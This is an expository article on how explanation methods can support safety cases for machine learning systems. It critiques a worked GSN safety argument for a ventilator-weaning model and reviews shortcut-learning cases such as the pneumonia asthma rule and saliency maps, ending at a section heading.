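During data collection, explanations of an early version of the model may reveal gaps in the data. For example, if explanations keep marking umbrellas as important in a detector's pictures, the engineers may discover that almost everyone in their rainy pictures carries one. During training, an explanation of the whole model can help them choose its settings or decide what data to add. During verification, explanations can help them trace failed tests to a common weakness.

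Once the model is in use, people may need explanations of individual outputs, especially in conditions where the model is known to perform poorly and a person may have to challenge it or take over. After an accident, investigators could ask for a counterfactual, such as whether the detector would have found the victim if they had been wearing a lighter coat. The answer can inform the next version of the data.

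Most of these uses involve finding faults. A fault counts against the safety claim until the engineers have corrected it and tested the model again. If a search with explanations finds no faults, it supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found any that existed. A set of 200 heat maps, for example, may not include the pictures that would reveal a fault.

Ward and Habli suggest a more direct use for global explanations, which they say allow reasoning about "all possible future outcomes". This is true of a transparent model. But if a decision tree agrees with an opaque detector on 97 per cent of pictures, reasoning about the tree doesn't show what the detector will do on the other 3 per cent, which may include the dangerous cases.

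AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, shows where such evidence would go. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides safety case patterns and a process for generating the evidence. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method's six stages. Engineers identify which of the system's safety requirements concern the learned component, turn them into requirements for the model, and set requirements for the data. They then train the model, verify it on unseen data and integrate it into the system. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

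Ward and Habli's stages fit this sequence, but *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS's requirements for the model are always about performance and robustness. Related work adds interpretability to the properties a model should have. An engineer who follows AMLAS as it stands could therefore use heat maps to support a claim that the detector finds people in the rain, but would not need them to complete the argument. This seems a reasonable default for a pedestrian detector, but it would leave a gap for the retinal system if the hospital relies on doctors to check the diagnoses.

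### Burton's four categories

A stricter account of what an explanation contributes comes from Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. His model follows the same chain as ISO 21448, from an insufficiency to a wrong output, and adds the later steps that may correct the output before the system acts on it. Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

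1. Direct measurement of how often the whole system fails.
2. Evaluation of insufficiencies in the model, including how its errors are distributed, what triggers them and how robust it is.
3. Measures during operation that catch the remaining errors, such as a comparison with radar.
4. Measures during design that prevent insufficiencies, such as better training data.

Explanations fall into the second category, among what Burton calls "introspective measures". He warns that these may not directly measure properties that could lead to errors. They can still add confidence to other analyses. He gives the example of a heat map that helps engineers work out why the model failed on certain inputs.

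His formula for the argument shows what is missing. Write M for the model, Eₖ for a measurement of its k-th property on a sample of inputs Sₖ, and VTₖ for the target that the measurement has to reach. Let λ be the system's failure rate and AC the lowest acceptable rate of success. The argument is then

E₁(S₁, M) ≥ VT₁ and … and Eₙ(Sₙ, M) ≥ VTₙ ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

The arrow stands for an inductive inference, so meeting all the targets makes it likely, but not certain, that the system is safe enough. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible.

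An ordinary test fits the formula easily. The measurement could be the share of pedestrians the detector finds, with a target of 99.9 per cent. A heat map is a picture, so engineers would first have to turn it into a number, such as the share of the highlighted area that falls on the person's body, and set a target of, say, 80 per cent. They would then have to show that detectors reaching this target miss fewer people. Burton requires a clear correlation between the property and the failures that remain. Without that correlation, the heat maps add a term to the formula but do not reduce the leap of faith.

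Burton treats a lack of explainability as an exacerbating factor that limits causal analysis and the checks engineers can apply to the model's outputs. This is close to the older view of Willers and colleagues that incomprehensibility mainly makes safety hard to assess.

Looking inside the network can also contribute to the third category. Burton mentions monitors that detect unusual activity in the network's features, which can indicate that an input is unlike the training data. Engineers can measure what share of errors a monitor catches, so its value does not depend on whether anyone understands the features.

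### Gray-box methods and their limits

Willers and colleagues recommend "gray-box" methods, which include heat maps, such as those made by gradient-weighted class activation mapping, and changes that make the network's outputs more interpretable, such as having it output an object's attributes along with its class. They argue that these methods can contribute to a safety case by making test results more informative, for example by revealing that a detector relied on the stripes of a crossing, and by helping to estimate how uncertain an output is. If a detector nearly always recognises cyclists by their wheels and legs, a detection that depends on a patch of sky deserves less confidence.

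Willers and colleagues caution that these methods do not allow an analytical safety evaluation, meaning one that derives the network's safety from how it works. Developers must also show that the methods are trustworthy, which the paper calls "a non-trivial task". In a GSN diagram, a heat map would therefore need its own sub-claim that the highlighted regions are the ones the network used, with evidence to support it.

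Willers and colleagues do not specify when any of their safety concerns counts as sufficiently mitigated, so a developer can cite gray-box methods as a mitigation for incomprehensibility without being able to say how much of the problem remains. *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), which proposes an interpretable pedestrian detector, calls it an open question whether post-hoc methods mitigate the safety concerns of trained networks at all.

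### Building human concepts into the model

Some researchers have responded by changing the safety case's requirements for the network. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), working at the car-parts supplier Continental, wrote a GSN template that includes the goal "Correct concepts and relations are used" alongside goals for test results and robustness. For instance, a network that reads speed limits should be able to tell digits apart. Heat maps can support this goal, but Schwalbe and Schels saw a lack of quantitative methods.

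In one attempt to supply an explanation for a safety case, researchers used a network that recognised 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They trained a small linear model to predict where the digit 3 was in the picture from the outputs of one of the network's middle layers. If this works, the layer contains information about the digit. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The best method averaged 0.47. Even a perfect score would not prove that the network uses the digit to reach its answer. To show that, one can measure how the answer changes as the layer's outputs move in the direction that represents the digit.

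Costa de Araujo and colleagues instead built the concepts into the network, using a design called a concept bottleneck model. A first network takes a picture of a traffic sign and outputs a yes or no for each of 43 concepts, which cover colours, shapes, digits and symbols. A second network receives only these 43 answers and identifies the sign. A roadwork sign, for example, is white and triangular with a red border and a construction-site symbol. In the imagined car, recognising this sign prompts the system to hand control back to the driver.

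The researchers use the concepts in several parts of the safety argument. Engineers can require an ordinary network to find a certain share of roadwork signs. With the bottleneck, they can add a requirement for each of the four concepts, so that a failed test shows which one the network missed. They can also set rules for use on the road, such as that every sign has exactly one main colour and one shape, and flag answers that break them.

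The bottleneck reduced accuracy. Across 50 training runs, the bottleneck model averaged 97.34 per cent and an ordinary network 99.06 per cent, so the bottleneck model misread nearly three times as many signs. The researchers think better training could narrow the gap. Passing on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers is known to improve accuracy, but the exact values can carry information beyond the concepts, which makes the bottleneck a less faithful account of the decision.

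They also checked how the concepts and the final answers matched up on the test pictures:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The researchers take the zero as evidence of coherence, but the design makes it almost inevitable. Each kind of sign has its own combination of concepts, so the second network only has to learn a short table matching combinations to signs. The 57 pictures are more worrying, as the researchers say, because the network named the right sign from a faulty description. In one of them, the description included a red border that the sign didn't have.

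The best bottleneck model missed one roadwork sign, mistaking it for a yield sign. Its concepts show that the first network had overlooked the construction-site symbol. But a white triangle with a red border and no symbol breaks none of the researchers' rules, so the check on the road would not have flagged it. The researchers also propose measuring a mistake's severity by the number of wrong concepts. This mistake scores 1, the lowest score for an error in the concepts, although it is the kind that the system most needs to avoid. The list of concepts has only one entry for triangles, so it does not distinguish yield signs, which point down, from roadwork signs, which point up. An entry for the direction might have exposed the error.

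The first network, which has the harder task, is still a black box, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that when concepts tend to occur together, it is hard to tell whether a network has learned them separately. In their data, every roadwork sign has the same four concepts, so the network could recognise the sign as a whole and report all four. The retinal system has the same limit, since people can read what passes between its networks but cannot see how either one works.

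Pedestrians are harder to describe in concepts than signs, because the features that make up a person are subtle. *Leveraging Interpretability* uses parts of the body as its concepts. Patrick Feifel also works on pedestrian detection in a dissertation he defended in December 2025, and holds that making it safe means providing a structured safety argument with verifiable evidence. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) point out that repeated rounds of testing and improvement may require expensive retraining and are not guaranteed to end with a safe model.

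Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for everything a large language model does. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include causal arguments and mechanistic evidence among the building blocks of a safety case for such systems. But they write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms, so arguments based on understanding the components "cannot be fully applied".

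## A worked safety argument for weaning patients off ventilators

Ward and Habli's retinal argument supports a claim about what clinicians can understand. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses explanations to support the other kind of claim, that a model meets a safety requirement. The team, three safety researchers at the University of York and an intensive-care consultant in Bradford, trained a model on hospital records, applied three explanation methods to it and set out the results as a GSN argument.

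The model concerns patients on mechanical ventilators, which push air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. About 40 per cent of intensive-care patients need one. As a patient recovers, doctors reduce the machine's help in steps (weaning) and finally remove the tube (extubation). They may have to put the tube back urgently if they remove it too early, but waiting too long prolongs the risk of pneumonia and other complications. Planned extubations fail in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, according to *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2024). Doctors have no agreed protocol for choosing when to extubate.

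Every hour, the model receives 25 facts about a patient, such as heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator for the next hour, and a number below 0.5 means the patient is ready for extubation. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

### The patients behind the model

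The records come from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), which presented the first version of the model a year earlier, describes how the team selected patients. They started with 8,860 admissions and removed children and patients who died in hospital, then 4,643 admissions with missing or erroneous values. Of the remaining 2,685, they removed 137 patients who had spent less than eight hours on a ventilator and 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning the tube was reinserted within 48 hours. This left 2,299 admissions, about a quarter of the original number.

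Each exclusion has a reason. For example, a short spell on a ventilator usually follows routine surgery, and a death may have nothing to do with weaning. But a hospital would have to use the model before anyone knew whether a patient would survive or the extubation would succeed. The 231 admissions in the 2021 test set came from the same filtered group, so the results show how the model performed on patients for whom things went well, and largely leave out those whom a premature extubation would harm.

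Another difficulty is that the answers treated as correct seem to follow what the Boston staff did. Suppose a patient could have breathed unaided from six in the morning, but the doctor only came round at noon. The record would show six more hours on the ventilator, and training would penalise the model for calling the patient ready at seven. In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues name delays in assessing readiness as a common cause of late weaning. A model trained on such records could learn to repeat the delays, and a test on similar records would count its late answers as correct.

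### Choosing an opaque model

The team compared six kinds of model and chose a convolutional neural network, whose layers apply the same small sets of weights repeatedly across their input. The team measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold between "ready" and "not ready" varies. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

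For example, suppose the model outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for two patients who needed to stay on the ventilator, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two who were ready to come off it. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second gives four pairs. In three of them, the patient who needed the ventilator has the higher output, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1.

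Jia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.923 for the convolutional network, 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so people generally regard it as transparent. Jia and colleagues hold that a transparent model is preferable if it performs about as well as an opaque one, and some researchers would allow only transparent models in decisions of this kind. The case for using the opaque convolutional network therefore depends on its AUC being almost 0.1 higher than that of logistic regression.

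The 2021 results give some reason to doubt the size of that gap. There, the network scored 0.94 and logistic regression 0.83, but the AUC of each rival model was almost the same as its recall, the share of cases in a class that the model finds:

| Model (2021) | Accuracy | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86% | 86% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 84% | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 87% | 77% | 0.77 |
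| Ordinary neural network | 85% | 76% | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 81% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 61% | 0.61 |

This pattern arises when someone calculates AUC from a model's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores, because the area then equals the average recall of the two classes. If that happened for the five comparison models but not for the convolutional network, the network's AUC calculated the same way would be about 0.86, and its lead over logistic regression would shrink to about 0.03. This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the team's code could confirm or refute it. The 2022 paper gives no recall figures, so its table can't be checked this way.

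Even a sound AUC is only weak evidence that the network's predictions are timely. It summarises performance across every possible threshold, while the hospital would use only one. At a threshold of 0.5, the 2021 network was right 86 per cent of the time. A patient who spends five days on a ventilator receives 120 hourly predictions, of which about 17 would be wrong if errors were spread evenly. Neither accuracy nor AUC shows whether these errors fall an hour or three days before the right moment to wean the patient, a difference that matters a great deal.

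### Tracing an error to the training patients

Jia and colleagues next considered whether to train the network on patients whose extubation had failed. These patients' tubes may have been removed too early, in which case their records would train the network to recommend extubation too soon. The researchers trained one network without these patients and one with them, and accuracy differed only slightly. They then randomly picked one test case on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained without failed extubations correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

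To find out which training records lay behind the mistake, they used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training record counted for slightly more. Let ŵ be the network's weights after training, z a training record, z_test the test case and ℓ the loss on a single record. The influence of z on the loss for the test case is

I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test, ŵ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, ŵ)

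The last term, ∇ℓ(z, ŵ), is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on z rises as each weight rises. Giving z more emphasis pushes the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average training loss curves around ŵ. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way, and H⁻¹ accounts for this. The first gradient converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test case. A positive result means more emphasis on z makes the prediction worse.

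In a model with a single weight, the three terms are ordinary numbers. If the gradient is −3 for the training record and 2 for the test case, and the curvature is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1, so this record is harmful. With 10,000 training records, deleting it would lower the loss on the test case by about 1/10,000. The formula is useful because it gives an estimate for every record without retraining the network thousands of times.

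Three of the 15 most harmful training records for the chosen patient came from failed extubations. Among the most influential records in the failed group, Jia and colleagues found more harmful ones than helpful ones. They concluded that including the group could lead the network to classify patients as ready when they were not, so they left it out.

Three out of 15 is weak evidence. In the 2021 data, patients whose extubation failed made up about a tenth of those who were otherwise eligible. If each patient contributed equally, 15 records drawn at random would include three or more from this group about one time in six.

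Using a single test case is a bigger problem. When two yes-or-no models disagree, exactly one is right. Since accuracy hardly changed, either the two networks seldom disagreed or each was right in a fair share of those cases. If the randomly chosen patient had been one for whom the network trained with failed extubations was right, the same formula might well have shown those records to be helpful. Running the analysis on every disagreement would show whether the chosen patient was typical.

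The decision did not depend on the influence analysis alone, because the team had already excluded the 249 patients in 2021 on clinical grounds. That reasoning is sound for the labels, because a badly timed extubation is a poor example of good timing. But the developers could have kept these patients and relabelled the hours before extubation as "not ready", which might have helped the network recognise premature extubations. Other researchers make extubation failure the prediction target, as in *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024). Even if developers exclude the failures from training, they should still include them in the test.

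### Setting the inputs against a checklist

In the third step, Jia and colleagues wanted to show what they call clinical association, meaning that the network's predictions depend on factors that matter clinically. They preferred a ranking of inputs to a set of rules because clinicians say they want to know which inputs drove a prediction, and because experts agree more easily on important factors than on rules.

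The ranking comes from DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method for neural networks. It compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a chosen reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers until each input has a score. A simpler method would use the gradient and ask how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, but this can fail. Take a network that computes

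output = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

At a = 2 the output is 1, and a small change in a has no effect, so the gradient gives a score of 0. DeepLIFT compares the output with its value at a reference input. If the reference is a = 0, where the output is 0, DeepLIFT credits the whole rise of 1 to a.

Averaged over the dataset, these five inputs came out on top:

| Rank | Input | Clinical support |
|---|---|---|
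| 1 | Sedation score | The first item on a published weaning checklist asks for a cooperative, pain-free patient |
| 2 | Share of oxygen in the air supplied | Third item on the checklist |
| 3 | Ventilator mode | Some modes do not suit a patient who is starting to breathe alone |
| 4 | Peak pressure as the machine pushes air in | Shows how hard the ventilator is working |
| 5 | PEEP, the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs between breaths | Also part of the third item |

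Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues also consulted clinicians, and concluded that they had demonstrated a valid clinical association.

DeepLIFT scores can cancel out when averaged across a group, because they are positive when an input pushes towards continued ventilation and negative when it pushes towards extubation. If age adds 0.2 to the output for one patient in five and subtracts 0.05 for each of the other four, its average score is zero. In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues took the near-zero average scores to show that the network does not rely on sensitive attributes. To support that, they would need the scores for each group, or at least the average absolute score.

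The choice of reference also affects the scores. The team used an imaginary patient with the lowest value in the dataset for every input, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation and the sedation score, on which low numbers mean deep sedation. A real patient like this would be unconscious and probably near death. The network outputs 0.13 for this patient, which means ready for extubation. This is the baseline for every score in the ranking, even though nobody would expect a network to handle a patient so unlike its training data.

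It also means that an input at its minimum always scores zero, as the 2021 paper points out. One patient took no breaths of her own, and DeepLIFT gave her spontaneous breathing rate of 0 no importance, though a doctor would probably consider it one of the main reasons to leave the tube in.

A ranking also shows that an input matters without showing whether the network uses it correctly. Sedation could also rank first in a network that wrongly treated deep sedation as evidence of readiness. Knowing whether each score is positive or negative gives some help, but the group later conceded that importance scores have this limitation. In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023), they wrote that the scores let clinicians see whether the model uses the right inputs, but that it is "hard to know exactly how they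 affected that prediction".

Even if the network agrees with the checklist, it may have learned to recognise that the staff are preparing to extubate. Staff control the ventilator mode, the oxygen level, the PEEP and the sedation. When they think a patient is recovering, they lighten the sedation and turn the settings down. A network that had learned to recognise these changes would have a high AUC and a ranking that any intensive-care doctor would approve, but its predictions would add little to what the doctor had already decided. One could test this by training the network without these inputs, or by measuring how early its prediction changes relative to the first change of settings.

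Finally, clinicians' expectations are an imperfect standard. *Improvement in the Prediction of Ventilator Weaning Outcomes* (Kuo, Chiu and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25 to 40 per cent of patients pass a spontaneous breathing trial, in which they breathe with little or no help from the machine, and still fail to wean. A model that relies on the usual signs can make the same mistakes as clinicians. Comparing the model's ranking with their expectations is more useful for revealing a faulty model than for confirming a sound one. If the ranking had put ethnicity first, Jia and colleagues would have had good reason to stop.

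### Changing the answer for one patient

Jia and colleagues define robustness as a stable prediction under small variations in the input, and also want to show that the network does not rely too heavily on any one input. Their evidence comes from DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a program that searches for counterfactuals. It looks for changes that are small, few, different from one another and possible in practice, so a patient's age, for example, has to stay the same.

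They applied it to a 78-year-old woman whom the network would keep on the ventilator, with an output of 0.93. DiCE found three counterfactuals (a dash means no change):

| Input | Patient | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 119 | – | 110 | – |
| Breathing rate | 24 | 26 | – | – |
| Oxygen saturation | 98 | – | – | 96 |
| Share of oxygen supplied | 100% | – | 40% | – |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
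| Mean airway pressure | 14 | – | 10 | – |
| Volume per breath | 541 | – | – | 560 |
| Spontaneous breathing rate | 0 | – | 24 | – |
| Sedation score | −1 | – | 0 | – |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 124 | 108 | 118 | – |
| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| **Inputs changed** | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| **Output** | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

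Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five inputs have to change to reverse the prediction, and that this shows robustness for this patient. The search does not support "at least". Write x for the patient, d for a measure of distance and d* for the distance from x to the nearest input that receives the opposite prediction. If DiCE finds a counterfactual c, then

d* ≤ d(x, c)

because the nearest such input can't be further away than one already found. A robustness claim needs the opposite inequality, d* ≥ r for some safe margin r. The two counterfactuals with five changes prove that five are enough. Four, or even one, might also be enough if the search missed a closer case.

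The team's own results show that DiCE can include unnecessary changes. In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues took the second counterfactual and changed the arterial oxygen pressure back to 124. The output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169, so eight of the nine changes are enough to reverse the prediction. The first counterfactual also changes arterial oxygen, and the third changes the volume per breath by less than 4 per cent. Undoing these changes one at a time would take seconds and might reduce the number of changes to four.

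Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough, and suggest calculating a robustness score from many. An average of upper bounds is still an upper bound, so adding patients would not solve this problem. An exhaustive search would help. If 20 of the inputs can change and each has ten alternative values, there are about 50 million ways to change between one and four of them, which is a manageable number to check for a network of this size. If none reversed the prediction, five would be the true minimum for those values. To cover the values in between, engineers would need a mathematical proof. Jia and colleagues mention formal methods that can check robustness, some of which work on networks with millions of neurons, but did not use them here.

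Counting changed inputs is also a poor way to measure robustness to small variations. A sensor error that shifts ten readings slightly counts as ten changes, while a large change in one setting counts as one. The paper recommends straight-line distance for the robustness score. A prediction also should not always be stable. Every counterfactual in the table includes a successful breathing trial, which is a good reason for the prediction to change.

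The 2021 paper presents the model as a way to prompt clinicians to start a breathing trial. But for this patient, every set of changes DiCE found that would switch the prediction to "ready" already includes passing one.

Jia and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals could help a doctor plan a patient's care, although they stress that the model doesn't recommend treatment. Turning the oxygen down from 100 to 40 per cent, for example, would help change the network's output but could harm a patient whose lungs still need the oxygen. In the first counterfactual, the patient breathes faster and has less oxygen in her blood, which no doctor would aim for.

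### The argument as a tree

Jia and colleagues assemble this evidence into a partial safety argument in GSN. The top claim is that the model meets the timely extubation requirement, with the network and the requirement as its context. The strategy is to argue over the phases of development, with one claim each for the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation. The verification and validation claim divides into technical validation, performance, and clinical validation, and clinical validation divides into robustness and clinical association.

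| Claim | Evidence offered | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | The network's AUC is higher than that of transparent models | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence analysis behind the exclusion of failed extubations | Partly developed |
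| Technical validation: the software is correct and gives repeatable results | None | Undeveloped |
| Performance is demonstrated | The same AUC table | Supported |
| The model is robust | Reasons for choosing DiCE; counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| The model has a valid clinical association | Reasons for choosing DeepLIFT; the ranking, the medical literature and clinicians' views | Supported |

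The paper treats the two undeveloped claims as outside its scope, but they still matter to the top claim because the strategy is to cover every phase. An assessor examining the claim about the data would ask about the 4,643 admissions with missing or erroneous values and the 249 failed extubations. Under the rule that Bloomfield and colleagues use, an unanswered doubt about that claim would leave the top claim unsupported, even if the rest of the argument were sound.

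The supported claims have gaps as well. The evidence for performance is that the network beats five other models. Burton's formula would require a target for each measurement, and this argument has none. Nobody has said how many hours early or late a prediction can be and still count as timely, so no test result could show that the requirement is met.

The tree usefully gives the choice of explanation method its own claim, separate from the result, so an assessor can challenge DeepLIFT's suitability without disputing the medical literature. The supporting reasons concern the method's design, such as its ability to avoid the problem with gradients. But the tree contains no claim about the scores' fidelity to the network, and without one the ranking cannot show that the network relies on clinically sensible inputs.

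### The authors' limits and later work

Jia and colleagues write that the evidence does not justify using the network in a hospital, that clinical trials will often be necessary, and that explanations cannot assure safety by themselves. They add that demonstrating a valid clinical association "does not entail trust", a subject they leave for other work. No hospital had used the model when they wrote, so their descriptions of how doctors could use it at the bedside are only illustrations. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and that two evaluations of the same methods had led to different conclusions.

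Later summaries omit some of this caution. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a survey, describes a case study on extubation that is evidently this one or its predecessor, and concludes that explainability "strongly supports safety across diverse AI applications". One network, with robustness evidence from one patient, is not enough to support such a broad conclusion.

In a 2023 follow-up using the same network and patient, Jia and colleagues argued that a ranking of 25 inputs does not match how doctors think. Doctors are more likely to ask whether the patient has enough oxygen or whether the blood's acidity is normal, which can involve several measurements at once. The paper also cites research in which radiologists used only two to six cues to reach a decision. Jia and colleagues therefore sorted the 25 inputs into six groups, such as oxygenation, ventilation and acid-base balance,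 and suggested adding up the scores within each. This shortens the list, but equally strong scores for and against continued ventilation would cancel out within a group. The researchers planned to test with clinicians whether such explanations improve decisions.

Hughes and colleagues then set the model aside to study how consultants in English intensive-care units wean patients and where a tool might help. Few decision-support tools have lasted in practice. The team cites a review of 17 studies of tools for supporting patients' decisions, in which four tools were adopted and none remained in routine use.

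## Faults that explanations have exposed

The ranking of inputs gave the ventilator team no reason to suspect their model. In other projects, explanations have exposed models that got the right answers for the wrong reasons. These discoveries are the strongest evidence for using explanations in safety work.

Researchers call such a wrong reason a shortcut, and a model's reliance on it Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes Hans as a horse who seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them. The best-known cases in machine learning date from 2015 to 2021 and involve models that are now old.

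### Asthma as a protective factor

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

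Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatic patients were at lower risk matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to treat at home, it would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

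The test score could not reveal this fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. Predicting a low risk for them therefore made the model more accurate on the test, and correcting the fault would probably have lowered its score.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, because the training data were the same, but nobody found it in a network. They knew how to repair it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct the weight by hand.

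Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which gives 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. They used a model that anyone can read as a set of charts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as risk against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. This model had 46 curves and ten grids. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model nearly matched them.

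The asthma chart again showed a lower risk. The charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the earlier project had not recognised these two patterns as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate chart led them to a gap in the data. For 91 per cent of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, the code for a rate that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so if a hospital entered a healthy pulse of 70, the model would have no data near that value to support its answer.

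The charts show what the model does. A programmer might well have accepted the asthma chart, because a reader needs medical knowledge to see that it is wrong and knowledge of hospital routine to see why.

Engineers could also have found the fault in an opaque network. They could have switched each of the 28 categorical inputs (out of 46), such as those answered yes or no, for a few hundred patients and asked doctors whether the predicted risk moved in the right direction. This would have exposed the fault even if nobody had suspected asthma beforehand, although such a test is itself a simple form of explanation. A clinical trial might also have exposed it, but only by putting asthmatic patients in danger.

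The same pattern is harmless in other uses. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the original model was good for health insurers but needed repair before doctors used it in treatment decisions. Insurers need to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, whereas doctors are deciding what care to give. A safety case for the model would therefore have to state how it will be used before anyone could judge whether the pattern in the asthma chart is a fault.

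### How saliency maps work

For pictures, engineers use a saliency map, also called a heat map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to one output and shows the scores as colours. Charts for individual inputs do not work for pictures because the same pixel may show an eye in one picture and a patch of sky in the next. One method makes the map by covering patches of the picture with a grey square, while others use the model's internal calculations.

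The simplest of these uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. This can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, continuing down to the pixels. The basic rule is

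Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to it. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one unit below and 1 from another. They get 4 and 2. Because each step divides up the whole amount, the pixel scores add up to the output.

The choice of explanation method affects what a reader can find. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation and gradient maps to a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball but never the tunnel.

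A third method, Expected Gradients, compares the picture with many reference pictures. The score of pixel i in picture x is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here f is the model's output, x′ is a reference picture drawn at random, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the straight line from x′ to x. The average is over many draws of x′ and α. The plain gradient failed in the ventilator example on the function output = 1 − max(0, 1 − a). With a = 2 and a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between a and the reference gives 1, the full rise in the output.

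All of these maps show where the important pixels are, but not what they mean, so someone still has to look at the highlighted area and judge whether it should matter.

### Horses and copyright tags

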